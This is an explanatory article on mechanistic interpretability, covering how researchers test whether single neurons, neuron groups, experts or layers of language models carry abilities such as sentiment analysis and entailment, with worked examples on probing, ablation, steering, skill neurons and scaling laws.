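# Which Parts of a Language Model Carry Which Abilities, and What Scaling Laws Can Say About It

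## The question and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chatbots, coding tools and translation systems all work by repeating this operation many times. The network's smallest parts are neurons, which each output a single number. Neurons form groups, groups sit inside layers, and the layers make up the model. A component is any of these parts that a researcher treats as a unit, and its component size (some papers say "granularity") is how much of the model it includes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, investigate which components carry which of a model's abilities, among other questions.

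Researchers have found single neurons whose output predicts whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. They have also found groups of neurons that predict the same things. These findings complicate the natural guess that small parts do simple things, such as responding to commas or past-tense verbs, while complex judgements take a good share of the model. Nobody has a settled account of which size of part goes with which ability. How to divide a network into parts in the first place is also unsolved. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts this among the core open problems of the field, because the obvious parts often fail to match any clear function.

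### From tokens to layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary and looks up the vector for each token in the text. Each vector starts a residual stream, the running vector for one token that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

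A layer makes two additions to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them out. Leaving aside some rescaling, if h is the stream as it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Followed through all the layers, the final stream equals the starting vector plus everything that every component has added along the way. This is what lets a researcher talk about the contribution of one component at all. The contributions are not independent, though. What a late layer adds depends on what the early layers added before it, so taking out one term of the sum changes many of the others.

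The attention half of a layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, with the weights adding up to one. It then uses these weights to mix information from those tokens and adds the result to the stream. This lets the vector for "bank" reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward half, confusingly also called a "feed-forward layer", works on each token separately. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and often supply stored facts. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

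Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits each feed-forward layer into many separate blocks called experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that a small routing network picks a few experts for each token and combines their outputs in a weighted average. Each expert is a group of neurons that the designers marked out in advance, which makes experts convenient for studying neuron groups.

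*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 61 layers, and each receives a vector of 7,168 numbers per token. Every layer has 128 attention heads and 385 experts of 3,072 neurons each. One expert runs for every token, and the router chooses six of the other 384. Multiplying these dimensions gives the following counts.

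| Component | Number in the model | Number that run for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 61 | 61 |
| Attention head | 7,808 | 7,808 |
| Expert | 23,485 | 427 |
| Neuron | about 72 million | about 1.3 million |

The model's residual stream also differs from the standard design. It is four times as wide as the vector that each layer takes in, and small learned matrices mix its strands between layers. The simple sum above describes the standard design, but it is still a good first approximation for this model.

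### One neuron

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Some authors use the word more loosely; *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, applies it to any single coordinate of any vector inside the network. In the narrower sense a neuron has a simple form. The output of a feed-forward layer, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets it out, is a sum over its neurons:

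output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + constant

Here m is the number of neurons, typically four times the width of the stream. Each v is a vector that stays fixed after training, and each a is the neuron's activation, a single number that changes from token to token. Each neuron adds its v, multiplied by its activation, to the stream, so it can only move the stream along one fixed line. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 adds three times its v, and a neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing.

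The activation a comes from comparing the stream x with a second fixed vector k. In the older design, a = φ(k · x), where φ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading k and v as an entry in a memory, in which k matches some pattern in the text and v represents the tokens that tend to follow it.

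Current models mostly use gated neurons, which complicate this reading. A gated neuron has two input vectors and one output vector, and its activation is a product:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an example in which the gate vector stands for "the next token should be a verb", and both the other input vector and the output vector stand for the word "review". The neuron has almost no effect unless a verb is due. When one is due, it strengthens "review" if the stream already points towards that word, and pushes the stream further away if it points away from the word. Strongly positive and strongly negative activations therefore have opposite effects, and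 a study that records only whether a gated neuron is "on" will fail to distinguish them.

Neurons can make up almost all of a modern model's parameters. Each gated neuron in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three vectors of 7,168 numbers, so the model's 72 million neurons account for roughly 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion parameters.

### What counts as an ability

In this kind of research, an ability is success on a stated task under a stated measure, such as the share of correct labels on a fixed set of sentences. The definition is deliberately narrow because something as broad as "understands language" can't be measured.

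Sentiment analysis means labelling the attitude a text expresses. For example, the correct label for "The plot makes no sense and I enjoyed every minute" is positive. If there are two labels and they are equally common, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

Entailment, which many papers call natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *The Lifted Matrix-Space Model for Semantic Composition* (2017) quotes an example from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs that people wrote and checked. The first sentence is "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the second is "Some men are playing a sport", and the label is entailment. If the second sentence were "The men are asleep", the label would be contradiction. If it were "The home team is winning", the label would be neutral, because that could be true or false given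 the first sentence. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MultiNLI, a later collection of 433,000 pairs with the same three labels, to cover more kinds of speech and writing. With three equally common labels, guessing scores 33%, so 70% on entailment is further above chance than 70% on sentiment.

Entailment looks like the harder of the two tasks. The soccer example requires knowing that soccer is a sport and that "multiple males" can be "some men", and then comparing two whole sentences. One would expect such a task to need a large component.

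### How Xiao and colleagues posed the question

The question in its present form comes from a September 2024 survey, *Configurable Foundation Models*, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues. They wanted to treat language models as assemblies of reusable modules, which they call bricks, so that a device could load only the bricks needed for a request. This requires deciding how big a brick should be, and they reviewed the evidence at four sizes.

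They collected findings that some individual neurons respond to a word's position or part of speech, others to groups of related words, and others to particular facts. For neuron groups, they pointed to experts and to methods that adapt a model to a new task by training only a small set of neurons. Studies of older models had found word order mostly in the lower layers, grammar most prominently in the middle layers, and task-specific information near the top. Their evidence on the full model instead concerned how to combine models, such as a small fast one with a large slow one, or a language model with a vision model.

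From this they drew the intuitive conclusion, that "coarser-grained bricks with more parameters are better suited for addressing complex tasks". Then they gave the evidence against it. Earlier work had found skill neurons, single neurons whose activations are highly predictive of a task's labels, for sentiment analysis and for entailment. Other work had found groups of neurons with predictive functions on the same two tasks. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the match between sizes and abilities remains an open question. (They also ran experiments of their own, on how far different abilities depend on different neurons.)

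This evidence counts against the intuition less than it seems to at first. Xiao and colleagues come close to the reason when they remark that large bricks contain small ones, and that complex abilities may similarly break down into simpler ones. If a group contains a neuron that predicts sentiment, the group also predicts sentiment, because a classifier that reads the whole group can ignore the other neurons. Finding an ability at both sizes is therefore partly guaranteed. It is more informative to measure how much accuracy a group adds beyond its best single neuron, which we can't infer from the fact that both are predictive. We also can't infer whether the model uses the neuron to produce its answer or whether the neuron's activation merely varies with the label.

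The nesting suggests that a model is organized as a hierarchy, with small bricks for simple abilities inside large bricks for complex ones. Xiao and colleagues raise this possibility but qualify it, because functional groups form on their own during training and need not follow a plan made beforehand. They leave comparing the performance and efficiency of different brick sizes to future work. They also suggest that scaling laws might help explain the link between size and ability, but do not say how.

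### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how some quantity changes as a model, its training data or its computing budget grows. The usual form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes as its basic definition, is a power law with a floor:

L = L∞ + A·x^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. x can be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. A sets the scale, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as x grows. L∞ is the part of the loss that remains however large x gets, because text is never fully predictable.

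Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 2.10, an excess of 0.40. This example uses an α of 0.34. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists two published fits for model size, with values of about 0.34 and 0.35. Ten times as many parameters multiply the excess by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46, so the loss is 1.88 at ten billion parameters and 1.78 at a hundred billion. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.22 and the second by 0.10. Each halving of the excess requires nearly eight times as many parameters.

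On logarithmic axes, the excess loss, L − L∞, falls along a straight line with slope −α. The loss itself flattens out as it approaches the floor, L∞, so fitting a straight line to it gives the wrong slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six Pythia models with and without the floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. Exponents from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers treated the floor in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that slopes differ between experimental settings, and describes the formula as a local summary of data, not a universal theorem.

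Xiao and colleagues hoped this formula would help answer a question about parts of a model and particular tasks. In its usual form, however, x describes a whole model or its training, and L averages over every kind of text. To address that question, a scaling law would need to replace x with some measure of component size, or L with success on a named task, and preferably both.

### Reading, editing and auditing models

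The answer matters first to anyone who wants to interpret a model's activity, for instance to monitor it in use. Xiao and colleagues hope that an active brick will show which knowledge went into a response. That works only if the brick has one function, but they report that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Using a larger component doesn't necessarily help. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* points out that whole layers are few and easy to test but explain little, because each holds so much information at once.

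Finding the right component matters even more when editing a model, because changing the wrong one does damage. Researchers have altered a model's recall of single facts by changing a handful of neurons, and Xiao and colleagues imagine a safety review that goes through a model brick by brick and repairs or replaces whatever leads to unethical responses. Interventions on whole layers often have side effects well beyond their target, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* notes, so it helps to find the smallest component that carries an ability. However, Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly located and causally tested mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

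The problem is hardest for auditors who must show that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Behavioural tests can show that an ability is present, but Barez and colleagues argue that verifying its absence requires looking inside the model. Where to look depends on component size. An auditor could in principle check all 72 million neurons of DeepSeek-V4-Pro one at a time and still miss an ability that only a group of them carries. Checking every group is infeasible because n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, and for the 3,072 neurons of a single expert that number has 925 digits.

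## How researchers test what a component does

A claim that part of a language model "carries" sentiment analysis can mean at least five things. Each has its own test, and a component can pass one test and fail the others.

| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The component predicts the answer (predictivity) | Probe: train a small classifier on the component's activations | The classifier labels new examples correctly |
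| The model needs the component (necessity) | Ablation: switch the component off or fix its value | The model gets worse at the task |
| The component is enough by itself (sufficiency) | Keep the component and switch off the parts around it | The model still performs the task |
| The component serves this ability and not others (specificity) | Cross-task comparison: ablate the component and test several tasks | This task suffers much more than the rest |
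| Strengthening the component changes behaviour (control) | Steering: raise or shift its activation | The output changes in the expected direction |

A probe only observes the model, while the other tests interfere with it as it runs.

### Probes that read only k neurons

The usual probe is a linear one, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a cut-off. Because it has thousands of weights, it can detect information spread thinly over the whole layer, so a high score is weak evidence of how much of the layer matters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits how many neurons the probe can use. Its k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, so at k = 1 it reads a single neuron.

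A layer contains far too many groups of k neurons to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice of which to read. They first discard neurons whose average activation hardly differs between positive and negative examples. They then train a probe on the rest, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those, and repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For small k, they also use an exact algorithm that finds the best set among the neurons left after the first step.

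Repeating this for values of k from 256 down to 1 gives a curve of accuracy against k, which measures how much a group adds beyond its best single neuron. If a probe scores 88% with one neuron and 90% with 256, one neuron holds nearly everything the probe can use. If the scores are 55% and 90%, and the curve levels off around k = 64, the probe needs several dozen neurons to read the answer. Gurnee and colleagues drew such curves for seven models and found that larger models need fewer neurons per property on average, with many exceptions. They scored probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Plain accuracy would overstate how well a probe detects a rare property, because if 1% of tokens have the property, a probe that always answers no is 99% accurate.

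When a probe's score rises slowly as neurons are added, the network may be representing the property in superposition, overlapping it with other properties across several neurons. But the property may also be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. A probe for "living female soccer player" could do badly with one of these neurons and well with three, even if each neuron represented only one property. The method also skips duplicate neurons, because a second copy adds nothing to the score. A property can therefore be read from far fewer neurons than carry it.

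### Two worked examples

Suppose two neurons, A and B, are each on half the time, independently of each other, and the correct answer is yes when exactly one of them is on. The answer is then yes half the time whether A is on or off, so a probe that reads only A scores 50%, which is chance. The same is true of a probe that reads only B. A classifier that reads both can score 100%.

But that classifier can't be linear, because the best linear rule gets only three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, settles on weights of zero and scores 50%. A k-sparse curve would therefore stay flat at chance, even though the pair fully determines the answer. It would reach 100% at k = 1 only in a later layer where some neuron had already compared the two.

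Ablation, by contrast, shows that the model needs neuron A, even though A by itself doesn't predict the answer. The model compares A with B, so when A is fixed at off, it outputs B. That is right half the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Suppose a model has ten identical neurons, each on when the answer is yes and off when it is no. A probe reading any one of them gets every answer right. The next layer adds up the ten and outputs yes if the total is at least five. Removing one neuron lowers the total for a yes from ten to nine, which changes no answers, so a researcher who ablated each neuron separately would conclude that none of them matters. If the removals accumulate, accuracy stays at 100% through the fifth and drops to 50% at the sixth, because the total can no longer exceed four and the model always outputs no. Keeping only one neuron fails for the same reason, even though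 that neuron holds the complete answer.

Information theory has names for these arrangements. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how the information that two components hold about an answer splits into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

A yes-or-no answer with even odds contains one bit. When the answer depends on whether two neurons differ, the whole bit is synergistic, meaning that it is available only from both neurons together. When the two neurons are copies, the whole bit is redundant, because either one supplies it. The two ablations show that a system is more robust when its information is redundant than when it is synergistic. The number of terms grows so quickly that the full calculation is intractable for six or more components.

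*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in six layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when an intervention leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they move away from their original values. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons mostly gave values near zero. When the researchers instead kept the six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

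The six neurons are therefore enough in those layers when the attention heads and all other layers run as normal. Any claim of sufficiency depends on what the researcher left switched on. It also requires that the layers matter, since otherwise any six neurons would pass. Shilov and colleagues checked this by removing all the neurons in the six layers except the four general ones, which gave a median of 3.15.

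The researchers then removed members of the group from the stripped-down layers. With all six neurons in place, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. Not every group has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

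### Information that a model encodes but does not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that best predict a property are the ones a model uses. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual model, and grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of each word's vector, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer.

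They ranked these neurons in three ways. The first used the weights of a linear classifier. The second used a classifier that assumes activations follow a bell curve and repeatedly adds the most informative neuron. The third, which they called Probeless, used no classifier and compared each neuron's average activation across labels, such as past-tense and present-tense verbs.

Their first finding is that a curve of accuracy against k depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the content of the neurons. They tested 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of them, one classifier given neurons in random or even reversed order beat the other classifier given its own top-ranked neurons. The bell-curve classifier often did well partly by memorizing which words had which labels.

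To find out what the model used, they changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at the words it then predicted. Zeroing them did little. In most cases about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could go without any effect on the output. They had much more success with a form of steering, in which they moved each chosen neuron from its average under one label towards its average under another:

new activation = old activation + α × (average under new label − average under old label)

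The multiplier α was larger for higher-ranked neurons. A successful shift of tense changes "makes" to "made" without changing the rest of the meaning. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the Probeless ranking made 49% of the model's predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking made only 1% of predictions wrong, and 0% were the right word with the wrong gender.

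The bell-curve ranking had picked the best small sets of neurons for probing, but it generally did worst at steering. For Spanish gender in the last layer, its effect levelled off at 16% of predictions after 110 neurons, while Probeless reached 35% with 60. The neurons useful to a probe only partly overlapped with those the model used.

M-BERT is very different from current models, and word endings are very different from entailment, but newer work also finds a gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that detects whether Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true statement. It splits the probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour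 flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Probes can also fail to recover information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing an object's activations changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from an object's activations, but replacing them had no effect. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a part is irrelevant.

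Zeroing and steering gave different results in M-BERT, possibly because of redundancy. If other neurons carry the same information, removing 50 leaves enough of it behind, while pushing 50 hard in one direction can outweigh the rest. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reviews amnesic probing, a 2021 method that addresses redundancy by repeatedly removing the directions from which a linear classifier can read a property. The method's inventors concluded that a probe's accuracy in reading a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

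Steering can show that changing a component changes the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes more generally that when intervening on one set of parts changes behaviour, intervening on other sets could change it equally well.

### Why breaking a model does not locate an ability

Removing a few units can disable a language model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of units whose removal would do this. They added random noise to the input vectors of a short text 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they zeroed units in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a lower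 value means better prediction. In every model, zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough. The table gives five of the results on Wikipedia text, with the losses calculated from the perplexities.

| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before → after | Loss before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 → 6.25 × 10²¹ | 2.3 → 50.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 → 1.58 million | 2.9 → 14.3 |
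| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 → 3.86 million | 1.7 → 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 → 22,400 | 2.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 → 101 | 2.0 → 4.6 |

Qin and colleagues call the units neurons, but most are in the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, which writes the layer's result to the residual stream. They are closer to single coordinates of that result than to hidden units. In three small models, zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked units in the matrices that feed the hidden units raised perplexity only to between 43 and 498. Removing up to 1,000 random units from three large models also did gradual damage, so the critical units are exceptional.

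Testing one unit at a time would have missed the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Removing any three of them left perplexity below 25, but removing all four raised it above 1.5 million.

Removing these few units damaged the models so badly that the results don't show whether the units hold language ability. Three of the largest models scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the removals, in subjects from mathematics and programming to factual questions. A model that had only lost knowledge should still do about as well as blind guessing, which would earn about 25% on one of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, because each question has four options. A score of zero means that the model had stopped producing usable answers. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced a row of backslashes. A model that gave every token equal probability would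 have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3. The damaged model's perplexity was about 30 times higher.

Earlier work suggests that the critical units may supply constants the model depends on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical one. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. These numbers are practically the same whatever the text, so they have almost no predictivity for whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

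Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token's residual stream eliminates the sinks in LLaMA3 8B. Every later layer then works with attention patterns that did not occur in training.

Qin and colleagues leave open whether their critical units are connected to attention sinks, but one of their results fits such a connection well. In one experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, perplexity started at 5.54 and rose to 3.85 million when the seven units were zeroed, but only to 25.8 when the sign of their activations was reversed. If later layers used the content of these activations, reversing their sign should do at least as much harm as zeroing them. The damage seems to depend mainly on whether the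 activations are large. Setting the units to their average values, as Sun and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

A component that every task depends on doesn't explain how the model performs any particular one. Removing a neuron with a narrower role can affect mainly one kind of text. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responds to French in a model with 70 million parameters, the loss on French text rose by 8% and the loss on other text barely changed.

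### Random neurons, untrained models and unrelated tasks

With enough neurons to choose from, some will look predictive by luck. Suppose 100,000 neurons switch on and off at random while a model reads 100 sentences, half labeled positive and half negative. The best neuron will match about 71 of the 100 labels. Careful researchers therefore select neurons on one set of examples and score them on another.

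A probe can also score well by memorizing which label goes with each word. To check for this, Antverg and Belinkov used a control that Hewitt and Liang had introduced in 2019, in which each word gets an arbitrary label and the probe has to learn those labels too. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. A probe that scores 90% on tense and 85% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its score on tense is mostly evidence that it can memorize words.

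Researchers who ablate components need to compare the result with ablating the same number of random components of the same kind, because removing anything does some harm. The replacement value also matters. Some activations, such as the massive activations, may never be zero in normal use, so setting them to zero can change the result just because later layers receive unusual input. Replacing an activation with its average removes what varies with the text and keeps the constant part.

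Testing an untrained copy of the model shows which results come from the architecture alone. Even random weights pass on some information about the input words, and a probe may find it. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) found that, in trained models, pairs of attention heads in the middle layers held relatively more synergistic information, and those in the early and late layers relatively more redundant information. Pythia-1B lacked this pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

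The comparison with unrelated tasks can overturn a result that has passed the other checks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour, for six tasks in five models. They did this at two component sizes, once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and once with single neurons. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a matched random set. They then calculated a specificity gap for each task:

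gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

For circuits of attention heads and blocks, the gap between the harm to a task from removing its own circuit and the harm from removing another task's circuit averaged 0.7 percentage points. For example, removing the circuit for addition harmed addition about as much as removing the circuit for a science quiz. For circuits of neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A second method of finding circuits gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. The contrast also held when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros.

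A weakness of neuron circuits is that they vary widely between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each example and measured the share of its components that appeared in at least half of the examples of that task. The median share was 88.6% for heads and blocks but 3.9% for neurons. Most of the neurons that mattered for one addition problem did not matter for even half of the other addition problems.

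## Single neurons that predict sentiment and entailment

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit in a language model comes from a network that predates the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained this network at OpenAI to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. The network was recurrent, meaning that it read one byte at a time and carried a state of 4,096 units from each byte to the next. The best-known unit is usually called a neuron, but the units are coordinates of a running memory and resemble the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream more than the hidden units of a feed-forward layer.

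Radford and colleagues ran the network over IMDB film reviews and trained a linear classifier to label each review from the network's state at the end of the text. The final values of one unit had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on that unit labeled 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained, and OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, described the result in similar terms.

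The small gain shows only that the other units add little to the sentiment neuron. They could still hold much of the same information, and Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* that they do. Removing the sentiment neuron made a classifier's labels only marginally worse, and sometimes better. A classifier that read 100 random units beat the sentiment neuron. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so information about sentiment must be spread widely through the state. This is the same redundancy as in the earlier example of ten identical neurons, though surely messier. These results concern what a classifier can read from the state and don't settle whether the network needs the sentiment neuron to generate text.

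Radford and colleagues found some evidence that the unit controls the sentiment of text the network writes. They fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some of the negative samples also contained praise. They printed samples but gave no success rate, so the evidence shows that the unit influences tone but not how reliably.

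The unit also tracks something narrower than the sentiment of a whole review. Radford and colleagues described it as a running estimate of local sentiment and suspected that the network relied mostly on the last few sentences of long documents. Donnelly and Roegiest used adversarial examples to confirm that the final state is particularly sensitive to how a text ends.

An older classifier that only counts words and phrases of up to three words scored 91.87% on the same IMDB reviews. Judging sentiment in film reviews is therefore close to adding up scores for words, which makes it less surprising that one unit can carry it. The network did worse at comparing sentences. Its estimates of how closely two sentences are related had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 for a specialized model. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which contained only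 product reviews, while the test sentences described images and videos.

### How to score a skill neuron

The evidence on entailment comes from RoBERTa-base, a transformer from 2019. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) searched its feed-forward neurons in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 such neurons, or 36,864 in all. It learned to fill in blanks in a text instead of continuing it, and each token can draw on tokens to both its left and its right.

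Wang and colleagues start with prompt tuning. They place a blank and 127 extra vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the text. Each soft prompt occupies a token's position but corresponds to no word. Training adjusts the soft prompts, but not the model's own parameters, until the model tends to fill the blank with "Positive" for a favourable review and "Negative" for an unfavourable one. Wang and colleagues then read the neurons' activations at the soft prompts, which vary with the sentence because the soft prompts can draw on the text that follows them.

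Let a(p, x) be a neuron's activation at soft prompt p when the input is x. The neuron's baseline is its average over the training set:

baseline(p) = average of a(p, x) over all training inputs

The threshold rule answers 1 (positive) if a(p, x) is above the baseline and 0 (negative) otherwise. Acc(p) is the share of a separate development set on which this answer matches the label. A neuron that is reliably low for positive reviews is as informative as one that is reliably high, so the score counts both directions:

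Pred(p) = max(Acc(p), 1 − Acc(p))

For each neuron, they take the result from the best of the 127 soft prompts. They repeat the prompt tuning five times from different random starts and average the five results to get the neuron's predictivity. The neurons with the highest predictivity are the skill neurons.

Suppose a neuron's baseline at some soft prompt is 0.7. Its activations are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on four positive reviews, and 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3 on four negative reviews. The rule labels everything above 0.7 positive, so it gets only the positive review at 0.9 and the negative review at 0.6 right, and Acc is 25%. Reversing the rule gets the other six right, so Pred is 75%. If no other soft prompt does better in that run, the neuron's result for it is 75%. If its results in the other four runs are 87.5%, 87.5%, 62.5% and 75%, its predictivity is the average of all five, 77.5%.

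The development sets are large enough to rule out lucky matches, even though taking the best soft prompt for each of 36,864 neurons means choosing among 4.7 million combinations of neuron and prompt. If every combination matched the labels only by chance, the best would score about 52% on the 13,470 development sentences for one of the sentiment tasks.

Entailment needs an extra step because it has three labels. Wang and colleagues split MultiNLI (MNLI) into two yes-or-no subtasks, entailment against contradiction and neutral against everything else. They rank the neurons separately for each subtask, using soft prompts trained on the full task. To get a three-way answer, they train a small logistic regression on the activations of two neurons, the top one from each subtask. They handle three-way sentiment the same way.

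### Accuracy on sentiment and entailment

The table compares the skill neurons with the whole model after prompt tuning. The last two columns show controls in which the soft prompts are untrained random vectors, first in RoBERTa and then in a copy with random weights. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Number of labels | Whole model | Skill neuron | Random prompts | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
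| Sentiment: SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment: IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Sentiment: TweetEval (tweets) | 3 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Entailment: MNLI | 3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| Entailment: QNLI | 2 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| Topic: AG News | 2 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| Topic: DBpedia | 2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

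The QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and Wang and colleagues count this as a form of entailment. For the topic tasks, they kept only two labels from each collection (business and sport in one, companies and athletes in the other), so those scores are weak evidence about hard distinctions.

With trained soft prompts, one neuron does about as well as the whole model on every two-label task. On the three-label tasks, two neurons lose 2 points on entailment but 14 on the sentiment of tweets. Entailment looks like the harder task, so this result goes against the intuition that complex tasks need larger components. A possible explanation is that neutral tweets are more varied than neutral sentence pairs.

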